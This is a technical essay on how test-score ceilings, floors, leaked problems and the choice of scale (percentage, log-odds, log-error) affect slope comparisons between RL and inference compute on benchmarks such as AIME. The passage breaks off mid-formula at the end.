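# Benchmark ceilings and accuracy metrics in comparisons of RL and inference compute

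## The claim that RL compute buys less than inference compute

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI popularised them with o1 in September 2024, and the rest of the industry followed. A developer can make such a model better at hard problems by using more compute either to train it or when it answers. The usual evidence for how well each approach works is a chart that plots the percentage of test problems solved against compute on a logarithmic scale. People draw large conclusions from the slopes of these charts. But the percentage can't exceed 100, so the slope depends partly on where along the percentage scale someone measures it.

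### Training and thinking time

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of human text. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, or RL. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the training algorithm makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely next time. RL compute is the computation used in this stage. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers, for example by comparing a number with the answer key. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, and *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) says that rewarding only the right final answer pushes the model to search for a route to it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that launched o1, reports that RL taught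 the model to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question. Most of it goes to writing out the reasoning before the final answer. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that writes ten times as many tokens uses about ten times as much. A developer pays for RL once per model, but pays for inference every time somebody asks a question.

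RL compute and inference compute both vary so widely that people count them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is 10x, two are 100x, and four are 10,000x. Half an order is a little over 3x, because 3.16 times 3.16 is about 10.

A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold increase the same width, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. A straight rising line on such a chart is easy to misread. It means that every *multiplication* of compute by ten brings the same gain, which is a much worse deal than the same gain for every extra unit. Written out, the line is

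accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the slope, the number of percentage points gained per order of magnitude. Suppose b is 30 and a model scores 20 percent with one unit of compute. Reaching 50 percent takes nine more units. Reaching 80 percent takes another ninety. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, warned readers about exactly this: on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, costs that grow exponentially look like steady progress.

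### AIME

Most of the relevant charts use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong American high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America sets two versions a year. *TeamTR* (2026) describes each as 15 problems to be solved in three hours without calculators, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A computer can therefore grade the test instantly, and blind guesses are almost always wrong. The test is hard even for entrants who had already placed in the top 5 percent of an earlier contest. Their historical median is four to six correct answers out of 15, according to the *AIME* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models.

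Accuracy on AIME is the share of problems a model answers correctly on a single try, averaged over many tries. OpenAI's charts label this "pass@1". Averaging is necessary because the test is small. One problem is worth 6.7 percentage points on a single paper, or 3.3 points on a year's two papers combined, so one lucky run can visibly shift a score. To reduce this effect, Vals AI ran every model on the 2024 papers and the 2025 papers eight times each.

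The single-try rule also keeps unreported extra inference compute out of the comparison. On the 2024 papers, o1 averaged 74 percent with one try per problem. When OpenAI had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 83 percent. Using a learned scoring function to pick among 1,000 tries raised it to 93 percent. The same model's score on the same test therefore differed by 19 points between the method that used the least inference compute and the one that used the most.

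In 2024, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, solved only about 12 percent of AIME problems, which left plenty of room for improvement. By 2026 scores had saturated, meaning that they had bunched up near the maximum, so Vals AI stopped running AIME on new models. In its final table, from April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 98.1 percent, twelve models score above 95, and o1 scores 71. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report the same saturation at MathArena, the evaluation platform they run. GPT-5.5 reached 97 percent on AIME, and they retired the test, which they say can no longer tell frontier models apart.

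The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, has the most recent figures. It reports AIME 2026 scores of 99.2 percent for GLM 5.2, 97.7 percent for Beam and 97.1 percent for Inkling, but none for the other five models in the comparison. A score of 99.2 percent means about one wrong answer in 125 tries, which leaves very little room for a better model to improve. So AIME can show almost nothing about what extra compute does for the best models of late 2026. The charts behind the RL-versus-inference argument date from 2024 and 2025, when scores still covered the middle of the scale.

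### Ord's reading of the charts

OpenAI's launch post for o1 included two plots side by side. AIME accuracy rises with RL compute in the left plot and with inference compute in the right one. The vertical axes match, and both horizontal axes are logarithmic, but OpenAI left off the compute figures. In the caption, OpenAI reported smooth improvement with both. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which OpenAI published a few months later, also reports that more RL and more thinking time both help o1, but neither text compares the two.

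In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord pointed out that the RL line climbs about half as steeply as the inference line, and that this is a very large handicap on a logarithmic axis. A paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, followed in November.

The argument depends on how much compute each plot covers. Ord judged from the axes that both span almost exactly two orders of magnitude, or 100x. The paper reproduces another version of the plots with relative compute figures printed on it, and these figures confirm the 100x range.

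A 100-fold increase in inference compute raises o1's score from roughly 20 percent to roughly 80, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raises it only from about 33 percent to about 66. Ord regards the inference gain as typical. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, improved at nearly the same rate on another AIME benchmark, as did several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy. Ord also mentions that some combinations of model and test level off below 80 percent or follow a different slope, often a shallower one.

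The last step is an extrapolation. If RL gains half as many points per order of magnitude, it needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Multiplying inference compute by some factor I then does as much as multiplying RL compute by I squared:

log₁₀(RL factor) = 2 × log₁₀(inference factor), so RL factor = (inference factor)².

Raising accuracy from 20 to 80 percent takes either 100x more inference compute or 10,000x more RL compute. A smaller gain that takes about 3x more inference compute takes 10x more RL compute. The 10,000x figure depends on rounding the slope ratio to exactly two, and the unadjusted o1 readings give a figure closer to 4,000x.

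Widening the range from 33–66 percent to 20–80 percent requires extending the RL line well past both ends, so Ord looked for a longer one. OpenAI had shown one in its April 2025 launch video for o3, the successor to o1. That chart covers three orders of magnitude of training for o1 and one more for o3, on another version of AIME. Accuracy rises from about 26 percent to 88 percent over the full 10,000x increase.

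| Chart | Compute that grows | Increase | Accuracy | Points per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 launch, right-hand plot | Inference | 100x | about 20 to 80 percent | 30 |
| o1 launch, left-hand plot | RL | 100x | about 33 to 66 percent | 16.5 |
| o3 launch video | RL | 10,000x | about 26 to 88 percent | 15.5 |

The close agreement between the two RL slopes is the strongest part of the argument. The slopes aren't fully independent evidence, since both charts come from one company and include o1's training. Still, the o3 chart covers twice as many orders of magnitude as the other chart and nearly twice as many percentage points, and its slope is almost the same.

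What the o3 chart plots is uncertain. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that the presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the screen, and says only that the horizontal axis is "most likely" RL compute. It has a good reason for thinking so, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25 percent with 10,000 times less compute than o3. If the axis included pre-training, that model would have had so little training overall that it could hardly have solved any AIME problems.

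Thinking time may also have grown along with training. In its o3 launch post, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by a further order of magnitude. If the o3 results on the chart also used more thinking time, part of their rise is due to inference, and RL alone added fewer than 15.5 points per order of magnitude. That would strengthen Ord's case.

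Ord also compares successive models, o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5, and they seem to follow the same rule, that 10x more RL compute brings the same gain as 3x more inference compute. There is little evidence for companies other than OpenAI, because developers tend to keep their training curves confidential. Ord infers that these companies are probably not getting a much better rate, since their models perform about as well as OpenAI's.

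### What hangs on the factor of two

Poor returns on RL didn't matter much at first, because developers were using so little of it. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 might have raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. That is a good deal compared with tripling the length, and so the cost, of every answer the model gives. It stops being a good deal once RL uses as much compute as pre-training. Another tenfold increase in RL then raises the total from two units to eleven, a factor of 5.5, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies the total by nearly ten. Judging by a chart xAI showed at the launch of its Grok 4 model in July 2025, the company appeared to have already reached this point. Ord concluded that inexpensive gains from RL were nearly over, and that most further progress from reasoning models would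 have to come from longer thinking, which users or developers pay for on every question.

This conclusion is sensitive to the slope ratio because the ratio works as an exponent. Matching 100x inference compute takes 10,000x RL compute if the ratio is 2, but 1,000x if it is 1.5, so a seemingly small error in the slopes can change the required RL compute by a factor of ten. If the ratio is 1, the two kinds of compute are equally effective and the argument no longer holds.

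In both versions of the argument, Ord writes that the points on both o1 plots lie close to a line that is "presumably the central part of a larger S-curve". Ord had explained in the Forethought essay, nine months earlier, that the trend can't stay straight forever because nobody can solve more than 100 percent of a test. According to the essay, the trend tends to look straight between about 20 and 80 percent, and one should expect it to be steeper near 50.

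The slopes in the table come from different stretches of that curve. The inference reading runs from 20 to 80 percent. The RL reading from the o1 plot stays between 33 and 66, close to the middle, while the o3 chart reaches 88, beyond the region that Ord treats as straight. Ord compares all of them in plain percentage points, as if a point represented the same gain everywhere on the scale. Some of the twofold difference in slope could therefore come from the scale OpenAI used for scoring rather than from RL and inference themselves.

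## Why test scores flatten near the top and bottom

The S-curve that Ord expects comes from the way a test score adds up marks on individual problems. A model can't gain marks on problems it already solves every time, and a small improvement in its mathematical ability won't earn marks on problems far beyond it. Such an improvement raises the score only on the problems in between, and few of those remain near the top or bottom of the scale.

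### From one problem to a whole test

Exam designers describe this with item response theory, which puts test-takers and problems on one scale. Each test-taker has an ability, θ, and each problem has a difficulty, b. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

On the logistic curve, a model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. One more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent, and three more units raise it to 95 percent. The curve is symmetrical, so a model three units short has a 5 percent chance. The curve's slope is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is 0.25 at 50 percent but only about 0.01 at 99 percent. A small gain in ability therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much on a problem the model solves half the time as on one it solves 99 percent of the time. For the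 same reason, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes, a problem is most informative about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability.

A test score is the average of these curves, one per problem. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use this to treat a test as a set of weights on the difficulty scale. For n problems,

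score = (1/n) × Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − bᵢ)),

slope of the score = (1/n) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Each problem adds a bump to the slope of score against ability. The bump is centred on the problem's difficulty, with about nine-tenths of it within three units on either side. Where many problems have similar difficulties, the bumps add up and the score climbs quickly. So the slope at a given ability is roughly the share of the test's problems per unit of difficulty around that level.

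Take two imaginary tests of 15 problems. In the first, the difficulties are evenly spread at −7, −6, −5 and so on up to 7. In the second, twelve problems have difficulty 0 and the other three have difficulty 10. The formula gives these scores:

| Ability | Evenly spread test | Clustered test |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 23.5% | 1.4% |
| −2 | 36.7% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 78.6% |
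| 6 | 88.7% | 80.2% |
| 8 | 96.9% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

On the evenly spread test, two more units of ability raise the score by about 13 points nearly everywhere between 20 and 80 percent. The line bends only when there are no harder problems left. On the clustered test, the score rises 61 points as ability goes from −2 to 2, but less than 4 points as it goes from 4 to 8. A developer who saw only the clustered test might conclude that progress had stalled, although the same improvement from 4 to 8 adds 20 points on the evenly spread test.

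Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute raises ability by the same amount. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, scores would then rise in a straight line if the test's problems are evenly spread in difficulty, and in a staircase if they are clustered. *GIM* (2026), a test of 820 problems, gives some support for this supposition on the inference side. It finds that the number of tokens models use rises roughly exponentially with a problem's difficulty, so equal steps in difficulty go with equal multiplications of tokens. This doesn't prove that making a model write ten times as much would raise its ability by a fixed amount.

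A straight line on an AIME chart therefore partly reflects how the contest's writers chose their problems, and they do aim for a spread of difficulty. *Engaging Students Through Math Competitions* (2024), by the director of the programme that runs AIME, describes how hard it is to write exams that pick out the best students and still give everyone something approachable. Ord's comparison would need almost no correction if AIME behaved like the evenly spread test, because all the readings from the o1 and o3 charts lie between 20 and 88 percent, but it could be badly wrong if AIME behaved like the clustered one.

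### How evenly AIME's problems are spread

AIME problems are spread fairly evenly in difficulty, but with some large gaps. Sun, Yu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every problem on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams from the results of 12 models of very different sizes, with up to 32 tries per problem, and rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. Making the spread even would require moving problems by an average of only about 8 percent of that range. However, thirty evenly spaced problems would have gaps of about 0.03, while the largest gap in AIME 2024 is 0.18. In each of the three years, the five largest gaps together cover about half the range.

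Sun, Yu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, when a model improves only on difficulties inside such a gap, its score does not change, however often someone repeats the test. Under the logistic model, a rise in ability helps at least slightly on every problem, which reduces the effect of smaller gaps.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show how large the effect can get in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate varying numbers of solutions written by DeepSeek R1. This is imitation rather than RL, but the scoring works the same way. Increasing the number of solutions from 100 to 1,000 raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8.3 to 55.7 percent, while increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy only to 66.7 percent. The slope measured over the first tenfold increase is more than four times the slope over the second.

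Sun, Zhou and colleagues also sorted the 30 problems into 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard ones, which shows where the gains came from. In the first tenfold increase, accuracy on the medium problems rose from 8.8 to 93.4 percent, adding 28 points to the total and leaving little room for further improvement on them. Nearly all of the second gain came from the hard problems, which went from 28 to 52 percent, while the extremely hard ones stayed at about zero. This pattern is partly a result of the sorting, which was based on which models could solve the problems, and extra imitation data may also have become less useful. Still, the total score is bound to rise steeply when a model learns ten of the 30 problems almost all at once.

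The measured gap between two models also depends on the test. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the same models four mathematics contests from 2025. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.7 points on BRUMO, 7.5 on AIME and 31.9 on CMIMC, a harder contest. Some of this variation may reflect the models' different strengths, since the contests weight topics differently, but we can't tell from any one of these gaps how much better GPT-5 is.

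A similar pattern appears among much weaker models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compares seven small models built on the same base model. Their scores span 10 points on AIME 2024 but only 2.5 on MATH-500, an easier test on which they all score about 85 percent. The paper gives error margins of 3 to 8 points for the AIME scores, so a good part of the 10-point span could be luck.

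### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling is a useful check on this account because anyone can calculate the curve for a single problem exactly. A model answers the same problem many times, independently, and gets credit if any of the answers is right. Inference compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tries. If the chance of success on one try is p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

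1 − (1 − p)^k.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran this at scale on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on four of them and up to 250 on the fifth, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs. They call the share of problems with at least one correct answer coverage. Some of their results, with slopes worked out from the end points:

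| Model | Test | Tries | Coverage | Points per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (programming) | 1 to 10,000 | 0.02 to 7.1% | 1.8 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 1 to 10,000 | 0.27 to 57% | 14.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 100 to 10,000 | 82.9 to 98.4% | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 1 to 250 | 15.9 to 56% | 16.7 |

In the last column, Pythia-160M gains almost twice as much from extra tries on MATH as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which starts at 83 percent and has few unsolved problems left. When Brown and colleagues plotted models from one family on the same task, the curves looked like S-curves with the same slope, shifted sideways. Each model in the family needed about the same *multiple* of tries to move from one given level of coverage to another, but the number of points gained from a fixed multiple depended heavily on where the model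 started.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked why coverage across many problems rises so gradually when the chance that every try fails on any one problem shrinks exponentially. In Brown and colleagues' data from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, they found that each problem did follow an exponential, but the average over all 128 improved far more slowly, along a power law (a curve in which each tenfold increase in tries cuts the shortfall by the same factor).

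Scores flatten because success rates vary across problems. A model could score 50 percent with one try on two different tests. On the first, its chance of success is exactly 50 percent on every problem, so ten tries leave 0.1 percent of them unsolved. On the second, its chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The average failure rate after k tries is then 1/(k + 1), which leaves 9 percent unsolved after ten tries and 1 percent after a hundred. The average single-try score and the compute are the same on both tests, but the second has a few problems that the model rarely solves, so its coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) rises more slowly. That coverage is k/(k + 1), which is exactly the upper half of a logistic curve when k is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

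Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the shortfall (strictly, the negative logarithm of coverage) shrinks in proportion to k^−b if and only if the density of problems with a very low success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1). For evenly spread rates, b is 1. A researcher can therefore predict the power law from single-try success rates without drawing huge numbers of answers. In tests on synthetic data, this method estimated b with roughly a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage curve.

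AIME charts don't measure coverage, however, and coverage assumes that something can pick out the right answer. Brown and colleagues also tested practical ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 tries, the method that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, while coverage on the same answers rose by more than 15 points. A long chain of reasoning also isn't a set of independent tries, so the formula can't stand in for o1's inference curve. But o1's curve for the whole test can still have a very different shape from the curve for every problem in it.

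### Ceilings below 100 percent

The 100 percent limit is arithmetic, but many tests have a lower one in practice. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, allow for this with a longer version of the logistic formula:

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

Here, c is the problem's floor, d is its ceiling, and a sets how sharply the curve rises between them. If d is below 1, a model will sometimes get the problem wrong no matter how high its ability.

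One cause is errors in the answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) includes an arithmetic problem in which Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The problem asks how many he brought, but the key gives 9 instead of 6. *ASyMOB* (2025) reports labelling and formatting error rates of up to 5 to 10 percent in existing mathematical benchmarks. On a question with a wrong key, scores can even fall as models get stronger, because stronger models are more likely to give the correct answer, which is marked wrong. Land and Bikel searched for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions, and 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels.

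Brown and colleagues found a wrong answer key by accident. In 10,000 attempts at each of 128 school-level problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct matched the key at least once on all but one problem, and the key to that problem was wrong. Automatic tests for programming problems are often less reliable. Of the 122 CodeContests problems the team could check, 35 had tests that rejected some of the solutions listed as correct.

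Wrong answer keys probably don't affect AIME much. One wrong key among a year's 30 problems would limit a model that always answers correctly to 96.7 percent, but GLM 5.2 scored 99.2 percent on the 2026 exams.

Token limits are a more serious worry for AIME. Evaluators usually cap the length of an answer, and a model that reaches the cap before finishing gets no credit, a rule that *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states explicitly. With a cap of 32,768 tokens, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that four reasoning models reached the cap on 7 to 11 percent of their AIME answers, against less than 1 percent on MATH-500. If those all count as wrong, the models can't score above 89 to 93 percent with that cap. The cap probably lowers scores by less than 7 to 11 points, since the longest answers tend to be on problems the model might have failed anyway.

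Tighter token caps lower scores more, but the effect varies widely between models. *Broken Chains* (2026) allowed four models only a tenth of their usual tokens on AIME. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models fell to zero, while Grok still scored 83 percent. Gemini did better with no reasoning (67 percent) than with reasoning cut short (17 percent).

Token caps during training also affect scores. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes training a small model using RL with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which made its outputs much shorter but lowered its AIME score by 4.1 points. Caps complicate comparisons between RL and inference compute. If RL teaches a model to reason at greater length and the developer tests every version under the same cap, the RL curve will flatten as more answers hit the cap. RL will seem to have stopped working when the model actually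 needs more inference compute.

The last cause is that some problems are beyond a model's reach. None of the models that Sun, Zhou and colleagues trained on increasingly large sets of solutions made progress on the four extremely hard AIME 2024 problems. A method that never solves 4 of the 30 problems can't score above 87 percent, and a curve fitted to its scores would level off around there. Such a ceiling depends as much on the method as on the test, since DeepSeek R1, which had gone through RL, scored 9 percent on the same four problems, and a model that could run code scored 25 percent.

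### Leaked problems

AIME problems and solutions go online soon after the contest, so they can end up in a model's training data. A model that remembers the answer to a problem has a near 100 percent chance of getting it right, whatever its ability. Suppose 3 of 15 problems have leaked, and they are otherwise typical. A model that would have scored 50 percent without the leak will score 60 percent. Any further gain in ability will raise its score by only four-fifths as much as it would have without the leak, because the model can improve only on the other 12 problems.

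Balunovic and colleagues tested whether models had seen the AIME 2024 problems in training by comparing their scores on those papers with their scores on the 2025 papers, which many of the models could not have seen. They used human results to adjust for differences in difficulty between the two years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 papers than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest. New papers can overlap with training data too, since Balunovic and colleagues found eight AIME 2025 problems online in similar form, most of them easy.

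The effect of leaked test problems on a slope depends on which training data contained them. If the pre-training text contained them, the whole line starts higher and rises more slowly. If the RL problems included them, the model may memorise more of them as training goes on, and the RL line will be too steep.

### Floors

The same flattening occurs at the bottom of the scale. Guessing alone scores a negligible 0.1 percent on AIME, but 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options. That leaves only 75 points that depend on ability, so every slope is a quarter shallower than it would be without guessing.

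Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o1 on both kinds of test in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. On AIME 2025, GPT-4o scored 7.3 percent and o1 scored 73.3, a difference of 66 points. On GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science, they scored 48.1 and 76.7, a difference of 29. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on GPQA. Rescaling the scores so that 25 percent counts as zero widens the GPQA difference to 38 points, so guessing explains only part of why o1's lead is smaller there than on AIME. The rest must come from the problems themselves and from what o1 is good at.

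Partial credit can raise the floor further. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test presents models with false mathematical statements, and Dekoninck and colleagues calculate that a model that always declined to give a proof would score 66.7 percent. None of the open models they tested scored higher.

Tests also have practical floors. All eight Pythia models in Brown and colleagues' experiments scored zero on CodeContests, even with 10,000 tries per problem. The largest has over 150 times as many parameters as the smallest and is surely more able, but their scores don't show the difference. Designers who want to leave room at the top run into this problem. MathArena built its Apex test from 12 contest problems that the best models of the time could not solve, so those models began at or near the floor. The same models solved about half of the 48 easier problems in a companion set. Scores in that range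 should respond most to a change in ability, provided the models weren't solving the same 24 problems every time.

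## Rescaling scores: log-odds and error rates

Accuracy scales compress differences near 0% and 100%. Analysts usually correct for this by replacing each accuracy with a number that has no upper limit, then plotting that number against the logarithm of compute and measuring the slope. Log-odds and log-error are both common replacements, and the same data can give quite different slopes on each.

### What counts as equal progress

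The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a model with 80 percent accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. For an accuracy p, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The log-odds, or logit, is 0 at 50 percent, 2.2 at 90 percent and −2.2 at 10 percent. The logit is the inverse of the logistic curve. If a model's chance of solving a problem follows that curve, its log-odds on the problem equal its ability minus the problem's difficulty, θ − b.

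Log-error depends only on the error rate, 1 − p:

log-error = −ln(1 − p).

It is 0 for a model that gets everything wrong, 0.7 at 50 percent accuracy, 2.3 at 90 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent.

Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles the odds on the log-odds scale and halves the error rate on the log-error scale. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe log-error as a count of "nines of reliability", because each increase of 2.3 adds a nine to the accuracy, raising it from 90 to 99 percent or from 99 to 99.9 percent.

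The derivatives show how strongly each scale stretches a small change in accuracy:

d(log-odds)/dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / (p(1 − p)),

d(log-error)/dp = 1 / (1 − p).

At 50 percent, one percentage point is worth 0.04 in log-odds. At 99 percent it is worth about 1. By the chain rule, the slopes against compute convert in the same way:

accuracy slope = p(1 − p) × log-odds slope,

accuracy slope = (1 − p) × log-error slope.

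Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 0.7 to a model's log-odds, which roughly doubles its odds. The table shows the model's resulting score from various starting points, and what the score would be if the 0.7 were added to log-error instead.

| Starting accuracy | After adding 0.7 to log-odds | After adding 0.7 to log-error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.3% | 55.3% |
| 20% | 33.5% | 60.3% |
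| 50% | 66.8% | 75.2% |
| 80% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

In the middle column, the same tenfold increase is worth 17 points at 50 percent, 9 points at 80, about 5 at 90 and 2.5 at 95. An analyst who measured one method near 50 percent and another near 90 would find one slope 3.5 times as steep as the other, even if both methods responded to compute in exactly the same way. (The slope formula gives slightly larger figures, such as 17.5 points at 50 percent, because it describes the steepness at the starting point and the curve flattens on the way up.)

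### Where the two scales disagree

The last two rows of the table are almost identical across the two scales, and the first two are nowhere near each other. The reason is a simple identity:

log-odds = log-error + ln p.

When accuracy p is near 100 percent, ln p barely changes. Going from 90 to 95 percent adds 0.75 in log-odds and 0.69 in log-error. Going from 10 to 15 percent adds 0.46 in log-odds but only 0.06 in log-error, because successes rise by half while errors fall by only one-eighteenth.

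Scaling researchers often use this agreement between log-odds and error rates near the top. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) notes that a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 is approximately 1 − e^−x when x is large. If x rises linearly with log compute, the error falls as a power of compute, which is the usual form of a scaling law. Above 90 percent accuracy, a gain of 0.7 in log-odds per order of magnitude of compute is therefore nearly equivalent to an error rate proportional to compute^−0.3.

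There are other candidates too. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 pre-training experiments and fitted scores on twelve benchmarks with

−ln(accuracy) = A / compute^α.

When fitted to the smaller runs, this formula predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute to within about 2 percentage points on average. It implies a third scale, −ln(−ln p), on which scores rise linearly with log compute. On that scale, the step from 90 to 95 percent is 0.72, close to its size on the other two scales. The step from 10 to 15 percent is 0.19, three times the log-error figure and less than half the log-odds figure. The choice of scale therefore matters most at low scores, and the o1 and o3 readings start between 20 and 33 percent.

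### Perfect scores, guessing and averages

Both scales break down at a perfect score, where the error rate is zero and its logarithm is infinite. Log-odds also break down at a score of zero. Even well below 100 percent, a single answer can change the log-odds substantially. Eight runs through a year's 30 AIME problems give 240 answers. A model with two wrong answers has log-odds of 4.8, and a model with one wrong answer has log-odds of 5.5. That one answer changes the log-odds as much as the tenfold increase in compute in the example above, while near 50 percent it would change them by less than 0.02.

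A common fix is to add half an answer to both the right and the wrong counts, which keeps the log-odds of a perfect score finite. But a perfect score then comes out as 4.1 after 30 answers and 6.2 after 240, a difference that reflects only the number of answers. Reporting a range is safer. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on a million variations of school-level arithmetic problems and, for those that made no errors, reports an error rate between zero and 0.00053 percent. With that many tries, log scales can be useful even for scores that look identical. On one type of problem, the error rate was 0.025 percent for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. These rates are less than 0.04 percentage points apart, but the gap in log-odds is 0.88, as large as the gap between scores of 50 and 71 percent.

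Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing before anyone takes log-odds. If blind guessing succeeds at a rate g, the usual correction is

corrected p = (p − g) / (1 − g).

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* applies this rule to GPQA, where the guessing rate g is 0.25, so a score of 40 percent becomes 20. The corrected log-odds are ln((p − g) / (1 − p)). *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to follow benchmark accuracy during training. The correction has a large effect near the guessing rate. On GPQA, a rise from 30 to 40 percent adds 0.44 to the raw log-odds and 1.25 to the corrected log-odds, while a rise from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.81 and 0.86.

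Log-error slopes don't need the correction for guessing, because it shifts every log-error by the same constant, ln(1 − g). AIME scores don't need it either, because guessing hardly ever succeeds there. But on a multiple-choice test, a model that scores below the guessing rate has no corrected log-odds, and scores just above that rate are mostly noise. For this reason, Krajewski and colleagues left out runs less than 5 points above guessing. They also measured the guessing rate on multiple-choice tests, instead of assuming it, by averaging the scores of ten very small models.

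Averaging causes a subtler error, and this one does affect AIME. An AIME score averages over many problems, and the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. Imagine a test on which a model solves half the problems 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. Its score is 50 percent. Now add 0.7 to its log-odds on every problem. The easy half rises to 97.5 percent, the hard half to 9.6 percent, and the score to 53.5 percent. In log-odds, the score has moved by 0.14, a fifth of the true change on each problem. In general, if log-odds rise at the same rate on every problem, the log-odds of the total score rise at that rate multiplied by

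1 − Var(pᵢ) / (P(1 − P)),

where P is the score and Var(pᵢ) is the variance of the model's success rates across problems. The factor is 1 only when every problem is equally hard for the model.

This factor can also change as a model improves, which curves a line that should be straight. On the evenly spread test of the previous section, raising ability from 0 to 2 increases the log-odds of the score by 0.55, from 4 to 6 by 0.88, and from 6 to 8 by 1.38. The percentage score on that test already rose almost linearly with ability between 20 and 80 percent, so converting it to log-odds makes equal gains in ability look larger as the score approaches the top. AIME's difficulties are fairly evenly spread, apart from the gaps, so log-odds could overcorrect there too.

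*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids the problem by fitting a curve to each question and then calculating the total. This requires a record of which questions each model solved, but OpenAI's charts show only averages.

### When the real ceiling is below 100 percent

Both formulas assume a maximum score of 100 percent. If a test's practical ceiling is lower, they understate progress close to it. Suppose a token cap limits a model to 92 percent, and a tenfold increase in compute raises its score from 85 to 90. Its log-odds rise by 0.46 with a ceiling of 100 percent, but by 1.31 with the real ceiling, using ln(p / (0.92 − p)). The model gained five of the seven points still available, but an analyst who assumed the higher ceiling would report that extra compute had almost stopped helping.

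Log-error has the same weakness. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025), a paper on low-cost fine-tuning, writes the error rate as

error = κ × compute^−β + E∞,

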